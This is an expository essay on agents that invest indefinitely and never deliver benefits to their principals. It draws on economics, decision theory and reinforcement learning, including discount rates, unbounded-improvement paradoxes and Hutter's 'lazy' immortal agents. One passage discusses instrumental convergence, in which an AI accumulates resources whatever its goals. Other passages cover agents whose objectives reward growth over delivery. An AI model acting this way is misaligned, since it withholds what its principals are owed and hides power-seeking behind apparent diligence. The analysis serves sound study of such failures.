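# Agents that keep investing and never deliver benefits to the people they serve

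## Investing for people and delivering to them

In economics and law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on behalf of another, the principal. Trustees, pension funds, charitable foundations and now some software are agents in this sense. The review *Agency Theory* uses Kathleen Eisenhardt's definition, in which a principal "delegates work to another (the agent), who performs that work". Most of the theory concerns agents who shirk or enrich themselves. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works or everything it knows, so she tries to influence its behaviour through the pay set in the contract.

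An honest, competent and diligent agent can manage resources for decades, take nothing for itself, and still deliver nothing to its principal, because waiting always scores better under its objective. An objective is the rule an agent uses to score its available plans, and the agent follows the plan with the highest score. Investment means using resources to have more later, with no benefit to the principal in the meantime. Delivery means turning resources into benefits that the principal receives.

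*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who in turn delegates to an AI system. The manager is therefore both the client's agent and the system's principal. A transfer from the system to the manager is not yet delivery to the client, and a long chain of delegation can pass money along for years without benefiting the client.

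### A fund of 100 units

Suppose an agent manages a fund of 100 units that grows 5% a year, continuously compounded, and chooses when to hand the whole fund to its principal. After $t$ years the fund holds $100e^{0.05t}$ units, which is about 272 after twenty years, 1,218 after fifty and 14,841 after a hundred. Suppose also, for now, that the benefit is proportional to the money, so 200 units do twice as much good as 100.

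The agent's objective may give later benefits less weight. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that decisions about waiting in economics, evolutionary biology, psychology and machine learning share one rule. If $R(t)$ is the reward from acting at time $t$ and $G(t)$ is the weight that discounting leaves on it, the agent maximises $V(t) = R(t)G(t)$. The growth rate of $V$ is the sum of the growth rates of $R$ and $G$, so $V$ rises as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. The agent should wait until the two rates are equal and then act.

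For the fund, a discount rate $d$ gives

$$V(t) = 100e^{(0.05-d)t}.$$

At $d$ = 6% the value of delivery is 100 today, 90.5 in ten years and 60.7 in fifty, so the agent delivers now. At 3% it is 100 today, 122 in ten years, 272 in fifty and 739 in a hundred, and it never peaks. The agent waits for ever. Both rates are constant, so the comparison in year 50 is the same as in year 0, and an agent that had reason to start waiting never acquires a reason to stop. (At exactly 5% every date is equally good.)

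Moving the discount rate from 5.1% to 4.9% changes the best time to deliver from today to never, and reasonable people disagree about the rate by far more than that. The US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis used rates of 3% and 7%, the latter an estimate of the return to capital, according to the overview article *Circular A-4*. The budget office replaced that guidance in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. An agent that took its discount rate from the official guidance could therefore justify delivering immediately or never delivering.

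Tannira and Bettencourt regard the hazard of never collecting the reward as the most important source of discounting, ahead of impatience. The hazard rate is the yearly chance of losing the resources, the agent or the principal before delivery. A constant hazard rate adds to the discount rate, so an agent with 3% discounting and a 2.5% hazard faces 5.5% in all. That is above the fund's 5% growth rate, which is enough to make the agent deliver the fund today. Risk lowers the effective growth rate instead. In their model of a reward with random returns, the penalty is half the variance of the yearly return times the agent's risk aversion. If the fund had a volatility of 20% a year and the agent had a risk aversion of 1, the penalty would be 2 percentage points. Effective growth would then be 3%, equal to a 3% discount rate.

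Uncertainty about the hazard itself has the opposite effect, so an average hazard above the fund's growth rate does not guarantee delivery. Suppose the agent does not know the hazard, spreads its belief over many possible rates with an average of 6%, and has no other reason to discount. *Why wait?* gives a formula for the discount rate when that belief follows an exponential distribution, a standard choice. The rate starts at 6% and falls with delay, to $0.06/(1+0.06t)$, dropping below the fund's 5% growth after a little over three years. The value of delivery falls from 100 to about 98.5, passes 100 again after about seven years, and then rises without limit. Low hazard rates come to dominate the average because they give the fund the best chance of surviving long enough to grow very large.

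A high discount rate brings benefits forward, but it can also do harm, because it makes the agent postpone any loss that grows more slowly than the discount rate. A 6% rate that gets the fund delivered today would also make the agent put off forever a debt growing at 5%. Tannira and Bettencourt call that course seemingly rational but ruinous.

### One delivery or a stream of them

So far the agent has only had to choose a single date. Tannira and Bettencourt call this a point problem and contrast it with a path problem, in which the agent continually divides a stock between present use and investment. A foundation that makes grants every year faces a path problem.

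Letting the agent pay in instalments does not ensure that it will pay anything if benefits are proportional to the amount paid. The best time to pay out one unit of the fund then doesn't depend on the other units, so it is the same for all of them. In a simple version with yearly steps, the agent pays out everything now if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, and never pays anything if the growth rate exceeds the discount rate.

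The best plan pays out in instalments when benefits have diminishing returns, so that a second unit in the same year does less good than the first. If benefit rises with the logarithm of the payment and the discount rate is 3%, the best plan pays out about 3% of the fund every year, starting with 2.96 units at once, and the payments grow by about 2% a year. The previous example used the same fund and discount rate, but its best plan was never to pay out.

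### Four reasons why nothing arrives

The 3% case with proportional benefits is the simplest example of this failure because no delivery date is best. Delivering in year 51 is better than delivering in year 50, year 52 is better still, and so on, so an agent that insists on the best date never delivers. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, presented this as a dilemma for altruists who face an endless series of ever-better options. The essay *The philanthropist's paradox* describes a donor whose executors must keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible, so they never give it away. In *The Donor's Dilemma*, a donor called Smith earns 5% a year after inflation. Smith should give this year only if some charity today is at least 5% more effective per dollar than anything on offer next year, and he faces the same test every year, possibly for life.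 This is a paradox and not merely extreme patience because never delivering is worth zero, the worst outcome by the agent's own objective, and the agent reaches it by choosing what looks like an improvement every time.

A different complaint applies when a best plan does exist but delivers little, or delivers late. An agent that follows the plan has made no mistake, so the complaint has to be about the objective. For example, if benefits are still logarithmic but the discount rate is cut to 0.1% a year, the best plan delivers about 0.1% of the fund each year. Over the first twenty years, the principal receives a little over 3 units while the fund grows to about 266. A principal with twenty years to live would find that schedule useless.

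Misplaced trust in successors can prevent delivery even when delivering later is no better than delivering sooner. Suppose a new manager takes over the fund every year, forever, and each manager's objective is satisfied as long as somebody eventually delivers. Each manager sees no need to act this year, believing that the next manager is reliable and will either deliver or leave it to another reliable successor. Every manager reasons this way, so nobody delivers, and their belief that someone later will act is false. Logicians who study agents that trust their successors call this the procrastination paradox.

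Finally, the agent's objective may never have included delivery. A manager scored on the size of the fund has no reason to hand any of it over, at any discount rate. An agent can also accumulate money without valuing it for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means, including resources; *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several current formulations of it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that money, energy and computing power make an agent more effective at whatever ends it sets itself, but concedes that "any end" involves a good deal of idealisation. Even a weaker form of the claim implies that the principal cannot infer from a growing fund that the growth is for her.

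The accounts in all these cases might look much alike for decades, and so might those of an agent with present bias, which keeps postponing its plan to deliver next year. But the cases need different remedies. Applying a 6% discount rate to the principal's benefits would make the agent with no best date deliver immediately. It would not change the behavior of the manager whose score is the size of the fund, because that score does not include the principal's benefits.

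### Waiting that ends

Waiting often benefits the principal, so a rule against all waiting would be a poor one. Useful waiting differs from other waiting in that its advantage shrinks until it is gone.

Suppose the fund's growth rate starts at 5% but declines as good investments run out, by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every fifty years. With a 3% discount rate, the two rates are equal after 25.5 years. The agent then delivers 272 units, worth 126 after discounting, compared with 100 for immediate delivery. The wait also ends if the reward grows by a fixed amount each year. Its growth rate after $t$ years is $1/t$, so with a 5% discount rate the agent delivers in year 20. Tannira and Bettencourt also apply the rule to retirement. Wage growth slows with age while the death rate rises, and in their model the two rates cross between ages 62 and 67, close to when Americans retire. The match is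 less close than it sounds because they had to assume a death rate at 65 of about 0.7% a year, while life tables give 1.0 to 1.6%.

Waiting to learn more can also have an end point. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies an agent that receives noisy observations over time, each narrowing its estimate by less than the one before. Uncertainty can make delay optimal in this model, but under the paper's conditions, after a finite number of observations, more cannot improve the result. In one worked example, that number is eight. It is therefore reasonable to ask an agent that says it is still gathering information which observation would be its last.

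### What counts as on time

"Timely" has no single meaning, and an agent can be punctual in one sense and hopelessly late in another.

The right time to deliver can be when the principal wants the money. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) compares investing 10 billion dollars on behalf of poor people with giving it to them now. If the recipients put the money in an ordinary index fund returning 7% a year, they would have 8.68 trillion dollars in 2126 without the donor's help. The same goes for the 100-unit fund: a principal who can earn 5% herself loses nothing by early delivery and can change her mind later. The agent then needs some advantage over her to justify waiting, such as a better return. She may also have excellent reasons not to wait. Tannira and Bettencourt find that as consumption nears the minimum for survival, the return needed to justify putting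 any of it off becomes very large, so a 3% rate is too low for an agent investing on behalf of someone in that position.

Another meaning is delivery within the principal's lifetime. How firmly this limits the agent depends on how it enters the objective. *The philanthropist's paradox* considers a donor who cares only about people alive at the time of the decision, and supposes that 1% of that original population dies each year, so that none are left after a century. If the 100-unit fund is divided equally among such a population, the shares of the dead are lost, and there is no other discounting, the value of delivery is $100e^{0.05t}(1-t/100)$. This peaks in year 80, by which time four in five of the intended recipients have died. If the agent also updates the list of people who count each time it decides, it will not deliver in year 80 either, because the same calculation for the people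 then alive gives a date eighty years later. The donor in the essay can escape only by legally binding himself to a date, which he expects to resent when it comes.

The third meaning is a stated date, which is the easiest to check. Under US pension law, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2019), a plan must both begin paying by a required date and spread the money over the holder's life or life expectancy, so that payments are not "unduly deferred". A stated date will often conflict with the agent's objective. If the 100-unit fund must go to the principal in year 20, she receives 272 units, worth 149 at a 3% discount rate. Delivery in year 40 would be worth 223 at the same rate, so the agent will have a sound argument for extending the deadline.

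## Choices in which no delivery date is best

An agent that always has a sound argument for extending its deadline will never deliver. In the simplest case, the agent has a button it can press once. If it presses the button at time $t$, where $t$ is 1, 2, 3 and so on, the principal receives $t$ units. There is no discounting, and nothing can go wrong in the meantime. As with the 100-unit fund at a 3% discount rate and proportional benefits, each later time is better than the one before, but never pressing is worst.

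The same problem arises even when time is not involved. If someone offered to give the principal as many units as the agent named, the agent would have no best answer, because there is no largest number. When the choice is about when to deliver, the agent can fail without noticing, because an agent that hasn't pressed the button yet appears to be waiting for a better result, whereas one that refuses to name a number has plainly turned the offer down.

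There can be no best delivery date even when benefits are limited. Suppose pressing the button at time $t$ delivers $1 - 1/2^t$ units, which is a half at time 1, three quarters at time 2 and seven eighths at time 3. Each later time delivers more, but never pressing delivers nothing. The values get as close to 1 as one likes without reaching it, so they have a supremum but no maximum. The same can happen when an agent acts for ever instead of once. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker plays a certain action only at every $2^n$-th stage. As $n$ grows, the action becomes rarer and the payoff approaches 1, but no strategy earns exactly 1.

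### Why "always wait" looks optimal

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out what an optimal plan requires in their 1965 book on gambling, *How to Gamble If You Must*. Later authors extended the result to Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. Hordijk's version, in *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (1975), is that a plan is optimal if and only if it is both conserving and equalizing.

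Groenewegen (1981), in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*, calls a plan conserving, or value-conserving, if "no irrecoverable loss can be expected at any step", and equalizing if, from any late enough moment on, it collects almost all the profit still available.

To make this exact, let $V(s)$ be the best value still achievable from state $s$, whether or not any plan attains it. If an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, its loss is

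$$L = V(s) - r - \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The loss is never negative, since an action can't open up more value than was achievable before it. A value-conserving plan has a loss of zero at every step. An equalizing plan is one for which $\mathbb{E}[V(s_n)]$, the value still promised after $n$ steps, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

The proof is bookkeeping. Each step splits the value available into a part collected, a part lost and a part still promised. Adding up the first $n$ steps gives, on average,

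$$\text{collected} = V(s_0) - \text{lost} - \text{still promised}.$$

If benefits are never negative and the best value is finite, neither deduction can be negative. The plan therefore collects the full $V(s_0)$ in the long run only if both deductions are zero, meaning that no value is lost along the way and none is promised but never delivered.

As long as the agent has not pressed the bounded button, it can still get a value as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough. Waiting one more period therefore loses nothing, whereas pressing at time $t$ gives a value $1/2^t$ below that limit.

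| Plan | Lost | Promised for ever | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at time 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Press at time 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 7/8 |
| Press at time 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1,023/1,024 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Always wait" is the only plan in the table that is value-conserving, meaning it never makes a losing move. It is also the only one that isn't equalizing, because it delivers nothing. Choosing the time at random doesn't help, because any plan that might press has a positive probability of pressing at some particular time, and therefore an expected loss.

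An agent that checks its plan one step at a time is applying only the first test. This can ruin it even where a best plan exists. Suppose the button delivers exactly 1 unit whenever the agent presses it. Pressing today is optimal, and so is pressing in a thousand years. But waiting also loses nothing, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting will wait for ever. (The procrastination paradox among successors is a close relative of this case.)

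One way to guarantee that a best plan exists is to rule out endless waiting. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study an agent that tries to reach a target before disaster, such as an investor who wants to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. They prove that a best policy exists under some continuity conditions if every policy ends in success or disaster after finitely many steps. An investor who could stay completely safe forever would not meet this last requirement. She could wait forever without reaching her target, even if a plan with a 100% chance of success remained available every year.

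### Slow work and fast growth

The best value can be unattainable even without a growing fund, as in one of Hordijk's examples, which has only three states. It can be read as a job in which working faster makes a poor result more likely. A good result is worth 2 and a poor one is worth 1. In each period the agent chooses its chance $b$ of finishing well, and must accept at least a $b^2$ chance of finishing badly. If $b$ is 0.5, the job takes 1.3 periods on average and the expected result is worth 1.67. At 0.1 it takes 9 periods and is worth 1.91, and at 0.01 it takes 99 periods and is worth 1.99. The agent can get as close to 2 as it likes by lowering $b$, but if $b$ is zero it never finishes and the result is worth nothing.

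Discounting gives an agent a best time to deliver when the benefits are bounded, as they are for the bounded button. If each period's delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9, pressing is worth 0.61 at time 2, 0.64 at time 3 and 0.62 at time 4, so the agent presses at time 3. Hordijk and Tijms (1971), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, constructed a choice between waiting and stopping in which the benefit of stopping grows faster than the discount reduces it. If each period's delay halves the value of a benefit, stopping in period $n$ yields $2^n(1 - 1/n)$ units, which is 2 in period 2, 12 in period 4 and about 922 in period 10. Discounted back to period 1, these benefits are worth 1, 1.5 and 1.8, and later ones approach 2 without reaching it. Always waiting is worth zero, but stopping later is always worth more than stopping sooner, so no stopping date is best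 even with a discount of 50% a period. Marcus Hutter's examples of reinforcement learning agents that postpone their rewards have a similar structure.

### Wine, trusts, apples and reservoirs

Philosophers have arrived at the same structure from the other direction, by asking what a reasonable person should do. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine in a 1983 paper in *Noûs*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine goes on improving for ever. When should its owner drink it? The puzzle needs four premises:

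1. The wine is better on each day than on the day before.
2. The owner can wait as long as she likes.
3. She can drink the bottle only once, and all that matters is how good it is when she does.
4. She ought not to take an option when a better one is available.

The first three premises imply that drinking tomorrow is always better than drinking today. The fourth then implies that the owner ought not to drink on any day. It also implies that she ought not to leave the wine undrunk forever, since drinking it on any day would be better. So she ought not to do anything that she could do. The first three premises only describe the situation and are consistent with each other, so the fourth is the one to give up or weaken.

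Landesman's charitable trust has the same form, but the premises are more contentious. The first is now that a year's growth in the trust adds more good than a year's delay loses, which may be false of actual charities. The third is now a moral claim, that good done later counts for as much as good done today. The fourth is harder to give up than it was for the wine, because a trustee who settles for a very good date leaves people without help they could have had, while an owner who settles for a very good bottle deprives only herself.

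Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne presented the Satan's Apple puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another. She enjoys every slice, but God will expel her from the Garden if, and only if, she eats infinitely many. Staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. One slice cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off eating each slice whatever she does about the others. She therefore eats them all and is expelled.

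By predicting her own behaviour, the owner of the wine can see when waiting is a mistake, but the same foresight doesn't help Eve. Waiting today is better than drinking today only if the owner drinks on some later day, so it is a mistake if she never will. Eve can predict her behaviour perfectly and still have reason to eat the next slice. If she will refuse nearly all the later slices, she should eat this one, and if she will eat them all, she has lost the Garden anyway and should still eat this one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve can be perfectly rational and still be expelled, and that she lacks the ability to bind herself.

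Stephen Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility (the quantity that its objective adds up) that doubles every period. Each period, the agent may either tap the whole reservoir or give up a fixed amount of utility to maintain it for another period. Suppose the reservoir starts with 10 units and maintaining it takes 1 unit a period. An agent that taps it after ten periods ends up with 10,230 units, while an agent that never taps it is down 10 units by then and 1,000 units after a thousand periods. If the contents double, the upkeep does not grow, and the agent believes its horizon is infinite, maintaining the reservoir for one more period is always the better choice, so the agent keeps losing utility and never taps the reservoir.

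Subtracting a fixed amount for each period of waiting would have been enough to make the agent with the bounded button press it. If that amount is 0.1 units, pressing at time 3 yields 0.575 units, more than at any other time. This works because the gain from waiting another period keeps shrinking until it is smaller than the amount subtracted. It would not work in the reservoir, where the gain keeps growing.

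### "The real world is finite"

A natural response is that nobody has infinite time, wine that never spoils or a reservoir that doubles for ever. A theorem supports this response. Hordijk shows that a decision process has a best plan if it has finitely many states, finitely many options in each state, and finite total rewards under every plan.

The agent's behaviour, however, depends on whether its objective and its model of the world contain an end. Casper's condition is about what the agent effectively believes. An agent whose model has no last date will reason as if there were none, even if the universe has one.

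Setting a last date stops the agent from waiting for ever, but it may not bring delivery much closer. With the 100-unit fund, on the same terms as before, the best plan is to deliver when the fund must close, whether that is after a hundred years or ten thousand.

In some cases, an uncertain end creates a best delivery date. If the button that delivers $t$ units has a 1% chance of breaking in each period, the best time to press it is around time 100, and it has about a 37% chance of lasting that long. If the chance of breaking is 0.1%, the best time is around 1,000. This hazard therefore determines the best date, but a tenfold error in estimating it changes the date by a factor of ten. Because Casper's reservoir doubles, even a hazard of 40% a period would not stop the waiting.

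Casper also describes a coin game that shows how little a best plan may be worth to the principal. The agent starts with winnings of 2 units and can quit or flip a fair coin at each turn. Heads multiplies the winnings by some factor greater than 2. Tails on turn $k$ wipes them out and costs the agent $k$ units. Flipping once more before quitting always has a higher expected value than quitting immediately, so an agent that reasons one turn at a time never quits, and it loses 2 units on average. If the factor is 3 and the game stops after twenty flips, there is a best plan, which is to flip all twenty times. It is worth about 6,650 units on average, but the chance that it pays anything is about one in a million. A comment on the post *kelly betting vs expectation maximization* makes a related point about a gambler called Bob, whose bets each maximise his expected utility but whose policy as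 a whole is certain to leave him with nothing unless he runs out of time. Even with a time limit, Bob will almost certainly end with nothing if he stakes everything in every round.

The limit may instead be on the size of the benefit. If Casper's reservoir has a maximum capacity, the agent will tap it once it is full, because further upkeep would add nothing. If there were no upkeep, the agent would be in the same position as with the button that always delivers 1 unit, with a best plan but no reason to start on it today.

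### Settling for close enough

If no plan is best, the agent could accept any plan that is close enough. This weakens Pollock's fourth premise so that it forbids an option only when another is better by more than some margin. Dubins and Savage had not dealt with nearly optimal plans. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) gives the exact conditions for a plan to be nearly optimal. When benefits are never negative, the condition is roughly that the amount lost and the amount that stays promised for ever, as counted above, add up to no more than the margin.

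This answer works well for the bounded button. An agent that accepts anything within 1% of the best value can press at time 7, and one that accepts anything within 0.1% can press at time 10. The choice of margin is arbitrary, but it matters little here because the values of pressing at those two times differ by less than 1% of a unit.

Not every kind of margin makes the agent stop, though. Hordijk gives an example with the same payments as the stopping problem above, $2^n(1 - 1/n)$ in round $n$, but replaces the discount with a 50% chance of losing everything each time the agent continues. The best value still achievable in round $n$ is $2^n$, so stopping in that round loses $2^n/n$, which is 2 units in rounds 1 and 2 and more in every later round. An agent that tolerates a loss of up to 1 unit per step will therefore find stopping unacceptable in every round and continue until it has lost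 everything.

A margin set as a percentage avoids this. An agent that tolerates a 10% loss can plan to stop in round 10, and seen from round 1 that plan is worth 1.8 of a possible 2 units. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* describes the general result, due to Donald Ornstein, that when rewards are never negative, some fixed rule of action comes within any chosen percentage of the best value, although there may be none that comes within a chosen amount. But the agent has only a 1 in 512 chance of reaching round 10. An agent that plans to stop in round 2 has a 1 in 2 chance of delivering, although its plan is worth only half the best value. Many principals would prefer the second agent, but the objective does not account for that preference.

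A plan can also be close to the best on average and still treat the principal badly for very long stretches. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives an example of a decision-maker who can have a payoff of either 0 or 1 at each stage. He divides time into blocks, each vastly longer than all the earlier ones together, and before each block he decides at random, with a small probability, to take 0 throughout it. If that probability is 5%, his expected average payoff in the long run is about 0.95, but he is certain to choose 0 for a whole block again and again. If he does so for the block from stage 255 to stage 65,535, his average payoff at the end of it is below 0.004, and the next block lasts for more than four billion stages.

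None of this helps when the best value is infinite, as it is for the button that delivers $t$ units, because every plan with a definite date then falls infinitely short. The agent can achieve an infinite expected value by choosing its date at random: time 2 with probability 1/2, time 4 with probability 1/4, time 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the agent is certain to press eventually. But half the time the principal gets only 2 units. Doubling every date in the lottery would give the principal twice as much whatever the draw, but the expected value would still be infinite, so the objective ranks the two lotteries equally.

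### Choosing a whole plan and keeping to it

Much of the trouble comes from scoring a decision to wait today by the best outcome that could follow it. An agent that compares whole plans instead treats "always wait" as a single plan worth nothing, so every plan that ends in delivery beats it. Similarly, if Eve compares whole plans, she rejects "eat every slice" because it is far worse than "eat the first million", even though each additional slice looks like an improvement.

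Comparing whole plans does not identify a best one, since "press at time 1,000" still loses to "press at time 1,001". It also leaves the agent free to compare them again tomorrow. If every year the agent compares all the plans, rejects "never", and sensibly chooses to deliver in fifty years, it will never deliver, even though it chose a good plan each time.

Binding solves that part of the problem, because an agent that cannot revise its date will deliver on it. If Eve can commit herself to eating only the first million slices, she gets to eat them and stay in the Garden. But the agent can also put off binding itself. An agent that could commit today to delivering in year 50 could commit next year to delivering in year 51, which its objective ranks higher, so by that objective it is always better to commit later. Someone other than the agent may have to insist that it commit now.

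The agent still needs a delivery date. For the 100-unit fund at a 3% discount rate, committing to year 50 gives up about 2% of the value compared with year 51, and 63% compared with year 100. Whatever year the agent picks, a later one is worth more. Requiring only that it pick some date would be too lax, since it could then press the first button at time 1 and deliver a single unit. A threshold such as "deliver once the fund has grown tenfold" rules that out, but tenfold is no easier to justify than elevenfold. Under the agent's objective, every threshold is worse than the next higher one, so the objective can't determine which to use. The principal can choose one if she has a use for the money and knows when she will need it.

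## Planning horizons in reinforcement learning

Designers of reinforcement learning agents also have to decide how long an agent should wait, usually by choosing a single number. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. If the reward measures benefits to the principal, the agent delivers benefits whenever it collects reward.

When a task never ends, many different plans can have an infinite total reward, so the total can't rank them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual solution. An agent may count every reward in full if its task ends, but an endless task needs a discount factor, $\gamma$, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay. (A discount rate of 5% a year corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.95 per year.) The discount factor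 is part of the objective, so somebody has to decide how far ahead the agent looks. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, and admits that the horizon is the one significant arbitrary choice left in the model.

### Immortal agents are lazy

In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) considers an agent that earns nothing until it switches from one action to another. If it switches at step $k$, it receives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$, which is 1/2 at step 2, 9/10 at step 10 and 99/100 at step 100. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps therefore does best to switch at step $m$, its last, and the longer the lifetime, the later the switch. In the limit as $m$ grows without bound, the agent never switches and earns nothing, although it could have earned a reward as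 close to 1 as it liked by switching late enough.

This is the same failure as in the bounded button example, but here a designer could cause it by accident. A designer who never intended the agent to be infinitely patient could make it so by trying to remove the number $m$ because it seems arbitrary.

In Hutter's other example, an agent that works for $s$ days in a row may then take $s^2$ days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. With a lifetime of $m$ days, the best plan is one long stretch of work followed by one long holiday, with

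$$s + s^2 = m.$$

With a lifetime of $m$ = 110 days, the agent works for 10 days and then rests for 100. If it instead alternated two days of work with four of holiday, it would get only 72 days off. With $m$ = 1,001,000, it works for 1,000 days and then rests for a million. As its lifetime grows, the agent spends a smaller share of it working but waits longer for its first holiday, and an agent with an infinite lifetime never stops working.

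Hutter describes this as "immortal agents are lazy". The agent never stops working, but because it has no final day, it keeps putting off the step that would yield the reward.

Hutter did not object to the long wait when $m$ is finite, writing that "this is exactly what we want". He was unsure whether the choice of horizon matters much as long as it is large, and gave $2^{2^{16}}$ steps as an example. With that lifetime, the worker would take its first day off after about $2^{32768}$ days, a number with 9,865 digits. Hutter expected an infinite horizon to cause trouble only in unusual environments where rewards depend on what the agent did very long ago, but a fund that grows for decades before paying anything out is such an environment.

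The advantage of a fixed lifetime is that the agent keeps to its plan, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts one for that reason. But the lifetime is hard to know. As Hutter notes, how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs, and an agent that saves everything for its last day has no results to show them before then.

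### Average reward

A designer can avoid naming a lifetime by scoring each plan on its average reward per step over the whole endless future:

$$\rho = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right].$$

According to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), the average-reward criterion is particularly useful for cycling tasks, in which a good policy keeps returning to the same states.

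Maximizing average reward works surprisingly well in the worker example, where n days of work earn n² days of holiday and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1. An agent that repeatedly works for 10 days and then rests for 100 averages 10/11 per day. If it instead lengthens each stretch of work by a day, working one day and resting one, then working two and resting four, then working three and resting nine, its average approaches 1, the highest possible. Working forever averages zero, so the agent rejects it.

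However, Hutter points out that an agent can do anything for the first $k$ steps, for any finite $k$, without changing its average. If the worker idles for a million years before beginning its cycle, its average is still 1. On any day, starting and waiting until the next day satisfy the agent's objective equally well, so the agent may never start, as with the button that always delivers 1 unit. A single delivery adds nothing to the average whenever it comes, because one reward averages to zero over an infinite future.

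Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes two refinements that take delay into account. The first ranks plans with equal averages by their bias, which is the sum of the differences between each reward and the long-run average. If the agent earns 1 unit per step forever once it starts, starting $n$ steps late lowers its bias by $n$, so it starts immediately. But for Hutter's single reward, the long-run average is zero and the bias equals the reward, so the agent again has no best step.

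The stricter refinement is Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best one for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Hutter's single-reward example needs infinitely many states, because the size of the reward depends on the step at which the agent collects it. No policy is Blackwell optimal in that example, because the best step to collect the reward gets later without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

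### A horizon that slides forward

Chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead from the current position. An agent that does the same with Hutter's single reward, looking at the current step and the next, compares 9/10 for switching at step 10 with 10/11 for switching at step 11, and decides to switch at step 11. At step 11, it compares 10/11 with 11/12 and decides on step 12. It never delivers because it always plans to do so on the next step. Looking further ahead does not help, since an agent with a window of a thousand steps always plans to switch at the far end of the window.

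This agent breaks its plans because the weights it gives to future dates change relative to each other. A step just outside the window counts for nothing today and in full tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove exactly which weightings avoid this. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent, at step $k$, gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

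$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The weights may change as time passes, but the ratio between the weights for any two future dates must stay the same. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, but a sliding window does not.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small departures from the rule do little harm. The value an agent loses by changing its plans, judged by its original weights, cannot exceed the total amount by which the weights change. Rounding errors in a consistent rule therefore cause little loss, as does cutting off a discounted sum far enough into the future.

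Even an agent with a two-step window will deliver if it foresees its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. If the next player will switch, the current one should wait for the larger reward. If the next player will not switch, the current one should switch now, because no other reward lies within its window. There are only two stable patterns, in which players switch either at odd steps or at even steps, so the reward arrives at step 1 or step 2. This result requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change, and the theory gives the players no way to choose between the two patterns.

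In games like chess, Lattimore and Hutter think serious cases are rare, since few of them reward endless waiting. Managing a fund often does.

### Geometric discounting

Geometric discounting, the standard rule, multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that it is the only rule based purely on delay that passes the consistency test. The relative weight of two consecutive steps must be the same from every date, so the weight must fall by the same factor at every step. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed the formula in 1937, stressed that the assumptions behind it were arbitrary.

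Hutter's agent does switch under geometric discounting. Waiting from step $k$ to step $k+1$ multiplies the reward by $k^2/(k^2-1)$ and its weight by $\gamma$, so waiting increases the discounted reward only while $k$ is less than $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The table compares the resulting switching time with the effective horizon, the span of future time that contributes most of the agent's computed value. Hutter measures this horizon as the number of steps that hold half the total weight, or $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$.

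| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Switches at step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 0.99999 | 69,315 | 317 | 0.997 |

With a $\gamma$ of 0.95 per day, the worker also delivers, because its best plan is to work 5 days, rest 25 and repeat. Over 110 days it gets 90 days off, ten fewer than under the best plan for that lifetime, but its first holiday begins on day 6 instead of day 11.

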